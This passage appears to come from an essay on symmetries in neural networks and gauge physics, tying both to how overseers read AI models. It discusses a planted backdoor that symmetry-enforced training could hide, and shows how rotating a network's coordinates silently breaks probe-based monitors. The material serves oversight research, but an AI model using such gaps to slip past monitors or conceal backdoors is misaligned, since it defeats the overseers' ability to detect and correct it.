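Terin applies the idea during training, as a *soft* gauge fixing that penalises imbalance without forbidding it. If $n_{1,i}$ and $n_{2,i}$ are the sizes of unit $i$'s incoming and outgoing weights, and there are $H$ units, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\left(\log n_{1,i} - \log n_{2,i}\right)^2$$

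where $\lambda$ sets its strength. In a toy task with 20 hidden units, a weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.05$) made no clear difference to the error on new data, which was 0.516 with the penalty and 0.517 without. A strong one ($\lambda = 0.5$) raised the error to 0.63. At a high learning rate, a penalty of 0.2 kept training stable where it was otherwise unstable, but the error was higher (0.568 against 0.521). The penalty changes what the network learns, whereas balancing the weights after training changes nothing about the function. For an overseer who only wants to compare finished networks, balancing them afterwards is the better choice.

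Whole representations also have canonical forms. *Whitening*, which Cain recommends, rescales a representation so that it varies equally in every direction. The rotation remains arbitrary, but rotations don't affect cosines, so cosines between whitened vectors are the same in all linearly related coordinates. The cosines do depend on the inputs used to measure the variation. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the representation barely varies. In Cain's digits network, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening enlarged the direction with the least variance, including any noise in it, about 49 times as much as the direction with the most.

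*Alignment* means transforming one network, without changing its function, until it resembles another as closely as possible. The usual test is to average the two networks' weights and see whether the result still works. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the units gives a second network that also computes $x$, but with weights of −1 and 1 in both layers. If the two networks are averaged, every weight is 0 and the output is 0 for every input. Swapping the second network's units back before averaging gives the original network.

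Researchers measure success by the *loss barrier*, how far the error rises above the average of the two networks' errors along the straight line between their weights. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced three algorithms for reordering units that removed the barrier between ResNets, a common type of image classifier, trained independently on a standard set of small photographs. *Git Re-Basin* argues that, after accounting for reordering, training often leads to nearly a single valley of good solutions, though it also gives a counterexample.

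Reordering was not enough for transformers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, added rotations of the residual stream, and *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) gave a formula for the best rotation inside an attention layer. Li and Shen then extended the approach to models with billions of parameters. The table compares *weight matching*, which makes the two sets of weights as similar as possible, with *learned matching*, which adjusts the transformations to reduce the error of the networks interpolated between the two.

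| Networks | Tested by | Barrier without alignment | Weight matching | Best learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2-style models | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Large vision transformers | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia language models, 160 million parameters | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
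| Pythia language models, 1 billion parameters | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

When Theus and colleagues allowed only reordering in the residual stream of the small vision transformers, learned matching left a barrier of 0.45, so the rotations mattered. In the billion-parameter Pythia models, weight matching was slightly worse than no alignment. Li and Shen got their best results by transforming both networks instead of one. They also prove that transforming one network can always achieve the same alignment, so the improvement must come from an easier search.

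A high barrier may therefore mean only that the search failed. Li and Shen found a much higher barrier for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model than for a Pythia model of similar size, and they don't know why. A low barrier doesn't prove equivalence either, because it reflects only the average error on ordinary data.

Invariants are the natural choice where a short formula gives them, as in an attention head, because they need no search. A canonical form suits an overseer comparing many networks, since 100 networks need only 100 conversions, while aligning every pair takes 4,950 searches. But canonical forms can be brittle. If the rule sorts units by size, a tiny change in the weights may swap two units of nearly equal size, and any later comparison will mismatch them. Alignment works better for networks that are only roughly alike, as separately trained networks usually are.

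### Networks built without the symmetries

Another possibility is to build networks without these symmetries. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of doing this in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. In one design, they kept some of each unit's incoming weights fixed at random values during training, in a different pattern for each unit, so the units were no longer interchangeable. In the other, they replaced the usual nonlinear function with one that mixes units through a fixed random matrix.

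Fixing weights worked much better than the mixing function. For wide ResNets, the barrier at the midpoint between two trained networks was 2.64 with the standard design and 0.51 after alignment with Git Re-Basin. The mixing function reduced it to 1.49, while fixing weights reduced it to 0.03 without any alignment. At normal width, fixing weights still left a barrier of 0.93. The comparison also depends on both networks having the same fixed weights in the same places, so it wouldn't help with two models from different developers.

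Lim and colleagues also trained simple networks to predict an image classifier's accuracy from its raw weights. The predictions explained 33% of the variation in accuracy for standard classifiers and 59% for classifiers with fixed weights, which is encouraging for automatic weight inspection. However, prediction also improved for methods that already ignored the order of units, so removing that symmetry can't fully explain the improvement.

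The altered networks can take longer to train, and Lim and colleagues did not explore in depth whether people can interpret them more easily. The trained networks were often about as far apart in weight space as standard ones, even though averaging their weights worked. So even without these symmetries, the distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to how differently the networks behave.

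### Are some coordinates special?

A ReLU acts on each axis of a representation separately, so most rotations are not symmetries of the layer. The layer therefore has a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions. Each neuron is one of these axes. If every choice of coordinates were equally good, there would be no reason to study neurons individually.

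Godfrey and colleagues tested whether this affects what researchers find inside a network. They counted the units that responded to a recognisable concept, such as a type of object, then rotated the representation and counted again. In a standard ResNet-50, the count fell as they rotated away from the original neurons. It did not fall when they removed the ReLU at the point they were studying, and it rose in a more recent image model with no nonlinear function at that point. But the models without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, so removing it doesn't make a network easier to interpret.

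They also joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, with an adjustable map in between. When the map could only reorder and rescale units, the combined network lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers tested. When the map could be any linear map plus an offset, the network lost almost no accuracy. The symmetries of ReLU therefore explain much of the difference between separately trained networks, but one network's neurons aren't just a reordered copy of the other's.

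Training can also favour particular coordinates where the architecture doesn't. *Weight decay* is a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, which can differ between versions of the same function. Ignoring the offset, the sum is 13 for $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, about 400 for $0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(20x-10)$, and 12 for the balanced version, so weight decay favours the same balance as Terin's penalty. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found unusually large activations along some axes of the residual stream. They suspected that the cause was the training algorithm Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so depends on the choice of axes.

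Such axes are a reasonable place to start looking, but they reflect how the network was trained as well as what it computes. Someone could rotate the stream after training, adjust the weights to match, and get a network with the same behaviour and no unusual axes.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the right units?

Many researchers look for better units than neurons with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation vector using only a few of them:

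$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is an offset, the $d_i$ are the directions, called *features*, and most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero. If this decomposition always produced the same few features, they would be a canonical description that didn't depend on the original axes.

Sparse autoencoders handle rotations well. Rotating the activations and the dictionary together changes neither the reconstruction error nor the number of active features, so the best dictionary for the rotated network is the original best dictionary, rotated. Stretching the activations, however, makes errors in some directions count for more, so a different dictionary may be best.

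A more serious problem is that the dictionary can change even when the activations don't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

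The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller dictionary lacked. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the features of another and found that many of those features split into parts. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. So there may be no dictionary size at which the features are both complete and indivisible.

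In reply, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argued that researchers can improve consistency and should measure it routinely. With suitable design choices, the features of separately trained dictionaries matched with an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. This doesn't directly contradict the 30% figure, which counts shared features, but it shows that some of the disagreement comes from how researchers train the autoencoders.

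Any difference between two dictionaries trained on the same activations must come from the autoencoders or their training, since the network is the same. An overseer who relies on one dictionary may therefore mistake a quirk of the autoencoder for a fact about the model, or miss a feature that would have appeared with another random seed. Training several dictionaries and looking for features that recur is a sensible precaution, but recurrence doesn't show that the model uses those features.

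### Forcing a task's symmetries on every layer

A network's coordinates can also hide a simple algorithm. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers that learn to classify from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained 64 labelled points in seven dimensions, divided into three classes, and a new point to label. The task has its own symmetries, since reordering the seven features in the same way for every point doesn't change the right answer, and renaming the classes just renames the answer. The trained networks solved the task, but their weights had little visible structure.

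Lutz and colleagues therefore trained a second version in which every layer had to respect these symmetries. They randomly shuffled the features and the class labels before each attention layer and undid the shuffle afterwards. The shuffle was new on every pass, so a layer couldn't rely on any feature or class being in a particular place. A fixed shuffle would have had no effect, because the weights could have absorbed it.

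The weights of this version settled into a simple pattern, with essentially one number for the features and one for the labels in each matrix. Lutz and colleagues could then write down what each layer does. Let $X$ contain the examples' features and $Y$ their labels. Leaving out some details, each layer computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\alpha XX^\top + \gamma YY^\top\right), \quad X \leftarrow X + \alpha' AX, \quad Y \leftarrow Y + \gamma' AY$$

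where $\alpha$, $\gamma$, $\alpha'$ and $\gamma'$ are learned numbers. In words, each example gives the most weight to examples with similar features and labels, and then adds their weighted average to its own. This can pull the classes apart. The new point starts with a blank label, moves towards the examples it resembles, and collects their labels as it goes. Many researchers had expected such networks to imitate gradient descent, which would adjust a classifier while leaving the examples fixed.

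After averaging over five training runs, the probabilities that the two versions gave the correct class agreed with an $R^2$ above 0.98. The versions also responded similarly to small changes in the new point, and agreed somewhat less closely on which examples they relied on. The written-out rule matched the original network's outputs with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. The same pattern of weights appeared when Lutz and colleagues trained new networks on related tasks, including one in which 30% of the labels were wrong.

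These are strong results, but in a small setting. The transformers had one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers or normalisation, and the tasks were artificial, with known symmetries. It is unclear what symmetries one would impose on a language model. The algorithm also comes from the second network. The evidence that the original network uses it is that the two behave alike, which doesn't establish that they take the same steps.

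The method can also hide problems from an overseer. Suppose the original network had learned to favour one class under rare conditions, as a network with a planted back door might. Random shuffling prevents the second network's layers from treating that class specially, so an overseer who read only that network's weights would miss the back door. The only sign of it would be a difference in the two networks' behaviour on the inputs that trigger it.

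## When a change invisible inside a system shows from outside: the debate over empirical significance

A transformation can leave everything inside a system unchanged and still change how the system relates to its surroundings. Galileo described the standard example in 1632. Someone in the closed cabin of a large ship watches small flying animals, first while the ship is at rest and then while it sails at any steady speed. The animals fly the same way in both cases, and no experiment in the cabin can show whether the ship is moving, but anyone on the shore can see whether it is. The boost discussed earlier, by contrast, applied to the whole universe, so no one could observe it from outside.

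A symmetry has *direct empirical significance* if applying it to only one part of the world makes a real difference that nobody can detect from inside that part. Brading and Brown (2004), in *Are Gauge Symmetry Transformations Observable?*, adapt earlier work by Peter Kosso to set two conditions for this. The transformed part must differ detectably from the untransformed one in relation to some reference system, such as the shore, and what happens inside the two must be indistinguishable. The two observations can be made at different times. A moving ship may crash into rocks that a ship at rest would not reach, and the crash reveals the difference even though it also disturbs the cabin.

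A symmetry can also have *indirect* empirical significance, through the laws that go with it. For example, *Global Gauge Symmetry Breaking in the Abelian Higgs Mechanism* (2025) points out that the gauge symmetry of electromagnetism allows the field to couple only to a conserved electric current. Nobody disputes this indirect significance, but there is disagreement about whether gauge symmetries can also have direct significance.

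### Why gauge symmetries seemed to be excluded

A *global* symmetry, such as adding 1,000 volts to the potential everywhere, changes everything by the same amount. A *local* symmetry, such as a gauge transformation of the electromagnetic four-potential with the function $\Lambda$, can change things by a different amount at each place and time. Kosso, Brading and Brown, and Richard Healey held that local symmetries can't have direct empirical significance.

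The simplest argument for this view compares global and local transformations applied to one part of the world. If someone moves a ship two metres and leaves the shore where it is, no global shift describes the change, so the world is in a new state. But a local transformation can vary from place to place, such as two here and zero there, so changing one part and leaving the rest alone looks like just another local transformation of the whole, which only redescribes the same state.

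Brading and Brown give a more careful version for charged matter. Physicists describe the matter with a complex number $\psi$ at each point, whose angle is its *phase*. In suitable units, a gauge transformation adds $\partial_\mu\Lambda$ to the potential, as before, and also rotates the phase:

$$\psi \to e^{i\Lambda}\psi$$

Suppose we apply this transformation in one region but not in the region next to it. If $\Lambda$ drops suddenly to zero at the border, the potential is no longer continuous there, and comparing the phases on the two sides becomes meaningless. If $\Lambda$ falls smoothly to zero, the result is a gauge transformation of the whole system, which has no observable consequences.

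Greaves and Wallace (2011), in *Empirical consequences of symmetries*, found the older view puzzling. Every global symmetry is a special case of a local one, so it can't be true that all global symmetries have direct empirical significance and no local ones do. Physicists also often replace a theory that has a global symmetry with a more accurate one in which the symmetry is local, as happened with boosts in general relativity. It would be odd if the more accurate theory could no longer explain Galileo's ship.

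Healey defended the older view, but he also presented an apparent counterexample as a puzzle. Michael Faraday went inside a charged cube with lighted candles and electrometers, and couldn't detect the charge. Charge on a conducting cage spreads out so that its electric field cancels everywhere inside. Charging the cage raises the potential inside by the same amount everywhere, which is a gauge transformation of the interior, yet people outside can measure the charge. Healey asked why this isn't a perfect analogue of Galileo's ship, and concluded that there was a relevant difference. Greaves and Wallace disagreed with him about what the difference was.

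### Greaves and Wallace's framework

Greaves and Wallace divide the world into a subsystem, with state $s$, and its environment, with state $e$. Some pairs of states don't fit together. For example, if a field has the value 5 at the cabin wall in $s$ and 7 at the same wall in $e$, no state of the world combines them. When $s$ and $e$ fit together, $s * e$ is the combined state. The *boundary condition* of $s$ is the set of all environment states that fit it.

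A symmetry $\sigma$ of the whole acts on both parts:

$$\sigma(s * e) = \sigma_S(s) * \sigma_E(e)$$

This produces a new description of the same world. To find out whether the symmetry has direct empirical significance, we apply $\sigma_S$ to the subsystem, leave the environment unchanged, and see what happens.

A subsystem symmetry is *interior* if $\sigma_S(s) * e$ always exists and represents the same world as $s * e$, so interior symmetries can't have direct empirical significance. For example, a gauge transformation is interior if $\Lambda$ is zero near the subsystem's boundary, because we can extend the transformation to the whole world by setting $\Lambda$ to zero everywhere outside the subsystem.

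A subsystem symmetry is *boundary-preserving* on a state $s$ if $\sigma_S(s)$ fits every environment that $s$ fits. If the symmetry isn't also interior, then $\sigma_S(s) * e$ is generally a different world from $s * e$, even though only the relation between the subsystem and its environment has changed, as with the ship and the shore.

If a symmetry doesn't preserve the boundary, the transformed subsystem no longer fits its old environment, so the environment has to change too. Applying $\sigma_E$ would restore the fit but give us back the original world. To get a different world, we need an environment state $e'$ that fits $\sigma_S(s)$ and really differs from $e$. People inside the subsystem still can't detect the difference, but people outside can, even without looking at the subsystem.

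Several transformations may amount to the same physical change. Suppose one gauge transformation has $\Lambda = 5$ throughout a region, and another has $\Lambda = 5$ near the boundary but rises to 8 in the middle. They differ by a function that is zero near the boundary, so they differ only by an interior symmetry, and applying either one to the region produces the same world. Empirical symmetries therefore correspond to classes of transformations, which form the quotient

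$$\Sigma_S / I_S$$

where $\Sigma_S$ is the group of subsystem symmetries and $I_S$ is the group of interior ones. When a theory has only global symmetries, the only interior symmetry is to do nothing, so each class has one member. Making the symmetry local adds a vast number of transformations, but dividing by the interior ones leaves the same empirical symmetries as before. So a more accurate theory can still explain Galileo's ship.

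### The ship, the cage and the split beam

A boost of the ship isn't interior, because it changes the ship's velocity relative to the shore. It preserves the boundary as long as the cabin is well isolated. Isolation is never perfect, since even a planet in the Andromeda galaxy exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the passengers. Isolation also depends on the equipment. Greaves and Wallace note that Galileo's example would have failed with a GPS tracker in the cabin.

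Faraday's cage is different because the potentials inside and outside have to match at the wall, so raising the potential inside doesn't preserve the boundary. The environment has to change too, as it does when someone puts charge on the outside of the cage. Greaves and Wallace therefore compare the cage with Einstein's elevator, not with Galileo's ship. A laboratory falling freely in a uniform gravitational field behaves inside like one floating in empty space, but producing the field requires a real change outside.

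They admit that they have no general rule for when a change outside counts as realising a particular symmetry. Without one, someone could apply a symmetry to everything, make a small irrelevant change outside, and claim to have found an observable effect of the symmetry. The cage is therefore weaker evidence against the older view than it first appears.

Their best example, taken from the physicist Gerard 't Hooft, is a split electron beam. The two halves travel separately, then recombine at a screen and form an interference pattern. An experimenter can insert a device that rotates the phase of the upper half by 180°. Suppose that without the device, each half has $\psi = 1$ at some point on the screen. The intensity there is then $|1+1|^2 = 4$. With the device in place, it is $|-1+1|^2 = 0$. But measurements of the upper half alone can't reveal the device, because $|1|^2 = |-1|^2$. Rotating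 both halves also leaves the intensity unchanged, at $|-1-1|^2 = 4$.

The device applies a gauge transformation with a constant $\Lambda$ to the upper half. This doesn't affect the potential there, but $\Lambda$ has to drop to zero somewhere between the halves, which is the sort of jump that Brading and Brown ruled out. Greaves and Wallace reply that only the fields have to be continuous, not the function that transforms them. $\psi$ is zero between the two halves, and rotating zero gives zero, so the fields match. The transformation preserves the boundary here, but it isn't interior, because it would cause a mismatch in a state where $\psi$ isn't zero at the boundary.

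| Change to the subsystem | Interior? | Preserves the boundary of an isolated subsystem? | What people outside can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge transformation that is zero near the boundary | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Boost of a ship | No | Yes | Its velocity relative to the shore |
| Phase rotation of half a beam | No | Yes | A new interference pattern when the halves meet |
| Higher potential inside a cage | No | No | Charge on the cage |
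| Uniform acceleration of a laboratory | No | No | A gravitational field |

Brading and Brown had considered the beam and rejected it. They pointed out that the device changes the phase of one half *relative* to the other, whereas a gauge transformation of the whole rotates both halves equally wherever they overlap. This is true, but it doesn't refute Greaves and Wallace, who apply the transformation to only one half, while the halves are still apart. Brading and Brown also denied that half of a single electron's wave is a subsystem at all. Greaves and Wallace answer that we can use the word "subsystem" in whatever way is most helpful, and that the same equations could describe a classical charged field, whose parts are subsystems in the ordinary sense. (No such classical field exists in nature, but that doesn't matter to an argument about what the symmetry can do.)

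### Which gauge transformations qualify?

According to *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (2021), Simon Friederich derived the older view from three simple assumptions about direct empirical significance and when two states of a subsystem are physically identical. Murgueitio Ramírez has criticised those assumptions. In *Galileo's Gauge* (2015), Teh thinks that Greaves and Wallace can resist Friederich's conclusion, but that their own argument doesn't cover many gauge theories.

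Teh traces part of the disagreement to an ambiguity in the term "gauge transformation". In the formal sense, it is any smooth assignment of a group member, such as a phase rotation, to each point in space and time. In the other sense, it has to connect two descriptions of the same physical state, with the boundary conditions held fixed. Not every transformation in the formal sense is redundant, so on this reading people can agree that redundancy has no observable effects and still accept that some formal gauge transformations have them.

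Gomes agrees with Greaves and Wallace that we should look at the states instead of the transformations, but argues that they should have gone further. A field as written down depends partly on a choice of gauge. The physical states on the two sides, rather than the fields as written, have to fit together at the border, and comparing them requires an explicit convention for choosing which field represents each state.

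Gomes therefore reaches the narrower conclusion that only *rigid* gauge transformations, those specified by a finite set of numbers, can have direct empirical significance, and only in some circumstances. In a universe without holes or handles, electromagnetism provides no examples without matter, but it does when there is charged matter within the regions and none at the border between them. The split beam helps explain why. A constant $\Lambda$ leaves the potential unchanged and rotates only the phase of matter, so without matter it changes nothing. If there were matter at the border, rotating only one side would make the matter's phase jump there.

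The two accounts are more similar than they sound, at least for the beam. Once Greaves and Wallace divide by the interior symmetries, a single number, the constant value of $\Lambda$ at the boundary, specifies each remaining class. They count this as an effect of the local symmetry, while Gomes attributes it only to the symmetry's rigid part.

Requiring matter to vanish at the border is also an idealisation. *Symmetry Breaking through Superselection by Boundary Conditions* (2026) discusses a superconductor, which physicists usually represent as isolated by setting the relevant field to zero beyond the boundary. Real surroundings disturb the superconductor enough that the field can't be strictly zero there. The paper concludes that constant gauge transformations which also act on the boundary have direct empirical significance, but only in relation to the environment. Placing the boundary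 at infinity makes this easy to miss, because the environment then seems to disappear and the differences look like properties of the superconductor alone.

In later work, Wallace concentrates on theories in which a well-isolated part of any model is itself a model of the same theory, and any model can be embedded in a larger one. We can then ask whether applying a symmetry to one system and not to others produces a new situation. Physicists often isolate a subsystem by imagining that its environment is infinitely far away. Gomes prefers to consider only a short time. For example, a ship 100 metres from the shore, moving at no more than 10 metres per second, cannot reach the shore in less than ten seconds. This approach allows Gomes to treat the inside and outside of a black hole as two subsystems, although they are right next to each other.

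But *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) notes that interactions between the ship's contents and the shore may be too weak to noticeably affect the ship's motion and still undermine the case for treating boosts as gauge transformations. So we may not be able to call the ship's velocity redundant even when the ship is isolated enough for us to predict what happens in the cabin.

### Rovelli's two fleets

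The physicist Carlo Rovelli reached a similar point by asking why gauge theories describe the world so well if gauge is only redundancy. Rovelli's 2013 paper, *Why gauge?*, which shares its main title with the 2022 work mentioned earlier, imagines a fleet of $N$ spaceships that can measure only the distances between them. Let their positions along a line be $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Their Lagrangian contains only relative velocities, where a dot means a rate of change:

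$$L_x = \frac{(\dot{x}_2 - \dot{x}_1)^2 + (\dot{x}_3 - \dot{x}_2)^2 + \dots + (\dot{x}_N - \dot{x}_{N-1})^2}{2}$$

Adding the same amount $\lambda(t)$ to every position leaves this unchanged, even if the amount varies over time. The theory therefore determines only the invariants, which are the $N-1$ gaps between neighbouring ships, and not the position of any individual ship.

Now a second fleet approaches, with $M$ ships at positions $y_1, \dots, y_M$ and $M-1$ gaps of its own. When the fleets meet, they interact through the term

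$$L_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{2}(\dot{y}_1 - \dot{x}_N)^2$$

The fleets no longer have separate freedoms to shift by any amount that varies over time. The remaining gauge freedom is to shift both together. The joined fleets have $N+M$ ships and so $N+M-1$ gaps, but the invariants of the separate fleets number only

$$(N-1) + (M-1) = N+M-2$$

The missing quantity is $c = y_1 - x_N$, the distance between the fleets. Suppose the first fleet is at 0, 2 and 5, and the second at 9 and 13. The gaps are 2 and 3 within the first fleet and 4 within the second. Moving the second fleet to 19 and 23 leaves all three gaps unchanged but raises $c$ from 4 to 14. As with the two pairs of balls earlier, someone who had kept only the gaps within each fleet couldn't tell these situations apart.

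In three dimensions, describing groups of particles separately leaves out more information. Giulini (2026), in *The Meaning and Facets of Symmetry in Physics*, counts the independent quantities needed to describe a group of particles when only distances matter. For three or more particles, this is three times the number of particles, minus six. Two groups of three need 3 each, but all six particles together need 12, so the separate descriptions leave out six numbers. Three of these give the position of one group relative to the other, and three give its relative orientation.

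Rovelli concludes that gauge variables are "handles" by which systems can couple. The position $x_N$ has no physical meaning for the first fleet alone, but it is one of the two positions that define the distance $c$. Similarly, in electromagnetism, the electric and magnetic fields capture the invariant content of the theory (at least in a space without holes), but the standard equations couple electrons to the potential. Rovelli (2020) adds the example of a black hole in *Gauge is more than mathematical redundancy*. In general relativity, the position of a lone, non-rotating black hole is pure gauge, but astronomers can say where a real one is relative to its galaxy.

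Rovelli also argues that people can measure gauge variables but can't predict them from the theory of the system alone. The reading of a clock is the most familiar example. A theory of a pendulum may predict where the pendulum will be when the clock reads noon, but not what the clock will read when someone looks at it. Measuring a gauge variable couples the system to another system, and the result is an invariant of the combined system.

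### Objections to the handles

Teh (2013), in *Some remarks on Rovelli's 'Why Gauge?'*, accepts that gauge variables carry information about possible couplings, but doubts that Rovelli's fleets model real gauge theories well. The gaps between neighbouring ships capture everything about a fleet, while a gauge field also has invariants that belong to whole loops in space. The two fleets are also the same kind of system, and each can exist without the other. In electrodynamics, one system is a gauge field and the other is matter, and a realistic theory of matter with local symmetry already requires a gauge field. We therefore can't count the invariants of each part separately and compare the total with the whole, as Rovelli's argument does. Measurement also differs, because we compare matter with other matter, and the gauge field relates them.

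Teh says that a strong version of Rovelli's claim would require proof that systems can couple *only* through gauge-dependent variables, at least in some class of theories. In a 2017 talk, *Why gauge? Rovelli and Teh on electrodynamics*, Guay accepted some of this criticism but offered an example from condensed matter physics in which Rovelli's claim seems to hold up better.

Gomes (2019), in *Gauging the boundary in field-space*, objects that the handle could just as well be the fleet's centre of mass as the position of one particular ship. Gomes also argues that if the position becomes meaningful only once the other fleet appears, we no longer need it, because by then we can describe everything with the invariants of the joined fleets. Gomes thinks a handle has to be ready in advance for whatever might turn up, which means keeping many possible descriptions and the means of translating between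 them. In Gomes's analogy, if one region makes everyone speak Portuguese, another makes everyone speak German, and both destroy their dictionaries, neither loses anything until they meet.

Rovelli concedes that one can always enlarge the system to include whatever it couples to, and then use only invariants. So the counting argument shows that the invariants of the parts don't include all the invariants of the whole, but not that a lone fleet has a real position. Someone who thinks it has none can add $c$ to the description when the fleets meet, but can't work out its value from the gaps within each fleet.

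This narrower result is widely useful because it doesn't depend on the fleets being a good model of electromagnetism. Gomes (2019), in *Holism as the empirical significance of symmetries*, identifies direct empirical significance, under suitable conditions, with this failure of the parts to determine the whole. Gomes (2026), in *Making Symmetry Explicit*, adds that whether symmetries need explicit treatment depends on the task. Physicists describing a single universe can usually leave its local symmetries in the background, just as turning a globe doesn't change the Earth's geography. When they divide the universe into regions and rejoin them, they have to keep track of how the regions line up, either with additional variables at the boundary or with a shared convention.

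Almost everyone in this debate agrees that applying a symmetry transformation to the whole universe makes no observable difference. An overseer who finds a symmetry should therefore ask whether the transformation applies to the whole system or only to one part, while something coupled to that part stays fixed.

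## Keeping a monitor valid when the coordinates change

A probe is outside the network it reads, as the shore is outside Galileo's ship, so the question in the philosophical debate over empirical significance applies to probes by analogy. A transformation that changes only the network's coordinates can change the probe's scores, even though the network behaves exactly as before. Transforming the probe's coefficients together with the coordinates keeps every score the same.

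Suppose a representation is $h = (2, 1)$ and a probe has coefficients $w = (1, -1)$ and no offset, so its score is 2 − 1 = 1. Rotating the representation by 90° turns $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$, so $h$ becomes (−1, 2). If an engineer adjusts the later weights to match, the network's outputs stay the same. But the old probe gives −1 − 2 = −3, so a monitor that raises an alarm at positive scores would miss this case. Rotating the probe as well changes its coefficients to (1, 1), and the score is −1 + 2 = 1 again.

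Parts of a network can also end up in different coordinates from each other. A layer's output has to be in the same coordinates as the residual stream it joins. If the stream contains (2, 1) and a layer adds (1, 0), the sum is (3, 1), or (−1, 3) after a 90° rotation of everything. Rotating only the layer's output gives (2, 1) + (0, 1) = (2, 2), which is wrong in both coordinate systems. *ReSpinQuant* (2026) gives each layer its own rotation to make rounding easier, so it has to add a correction for this mismatch. *PrismQuant* (2026) uses one rotation for the whole stream and builds it into the weights, so the stream needs no correction. But an engineer who applies this rotation has no reason to update a probe that someone else trained.

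### Why equal outputs force related representations

An overseer who knows the rotation can apply it to the probe. With a new model, the overseer first has to find out whether any such transformation exists. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor prove that if two language models give identical outputs for every input, an invertible linear map takes one model's final-layer representations to the other's.

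This follows from the readout being linear. Suppose the representation $h$ has $d$ entries and the readout matrix $W$ has rank $d$, so that it leaves no direction of $h$ unread. Then the logits $z = Wh$ determine $h$, because one can pick $d$ vocabulary items with independent rows and solve $d$ linear equations. The same is true of the other model. If the logits are equal, both representations are linear functions of the same numbers, so each is a linear function of the other:

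$$h' = Gh, \qquad W' = WG^{-1}$$

The representations must also span all $d$ dimensions, since otherwise more than one $G$ would fit. Suppose one model's readout has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it turns $h = (2, 1)$ into logits of 2 and 1. Another model could represent the same input as (3, 1) and produce the same logits with readout rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). Here $G$ maps $(x, y)$ to $(x+y, y)$.

If only the probabilities have to match, the readouts can also differ by a vector added to every row, because this adds the same number to every logit and leaves the softmax unchanged. If each vocabulary item has its own offset, the representations can also differ by a constant vector $b$, which makes the relation *affine*, meaning a linear map followed by a shift, $h' = Gh + b$.

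Lee and Kondor also cover models whose outputs are only nearly equal. If the logits differ by a typical amount $\varepsilon$, the representations depart from a linear relation by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the readout's response to the direction that affects it least. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 0.2 when $\sigma = 0.5$ but 100 when $\sigma = 0.001$, which guarantees almost nothing. So two models with nearly the same outputs may still differ a lot in directions that the readout barely uses, and a probe may rely on one of those directions.

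The exact result holds only at the last layer, because only that layer is connected to the logits by a single linear map. Earlier layers feed into nonlinear functions, which can compensate for nonlinear changes. For example, one network might store a number $x$ in a middle layer, while another stores $x^3$ and takes the cube root later. Their outputs are the same, but no affine map takes $x$ to $x^3$ for every $x$. A middle layer can also contain information that later layers discard, so two models with the same outputs may have different information there.

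The theorem also can't apply to most pairs of real models, because its conditions imply that the two representations have the same number of entries. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 and Mistral-7B has 4,096, so Lee and Kondor's experiments on moving monitors between these models, which read activations 75% of the way through each network, are separate evidence rather than a test of the theorem.

### Which kinds of probe survive

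Anyone who knows the affine map between two sets of coordinates can convert any probe to the new coordinates by undoing the map and then applying the old probe. Lee and Kondor ask when the result is always a probe of the same kind. This matters to a researcher who allows only one kind of probe, because a property might seem readable in one set of coordinates but not in another, even though both contain the same information.

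They require the family of probes to be a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions, so each probe is specified by a list of numbers of fixed, finite length, and the sum of two probes is also in the family. Apart from the trivial family that contains only zero, the only such families that remain unchanged under every affine map are the polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives the ordinary linear probes, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of entries.

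These products can be useful. An overseer may want to flag a model that either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, which depends on the combination of risk and refusal. Lee and Kondor built such a test from one score for each. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.906, and a degree-2 probe reached 0.976. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

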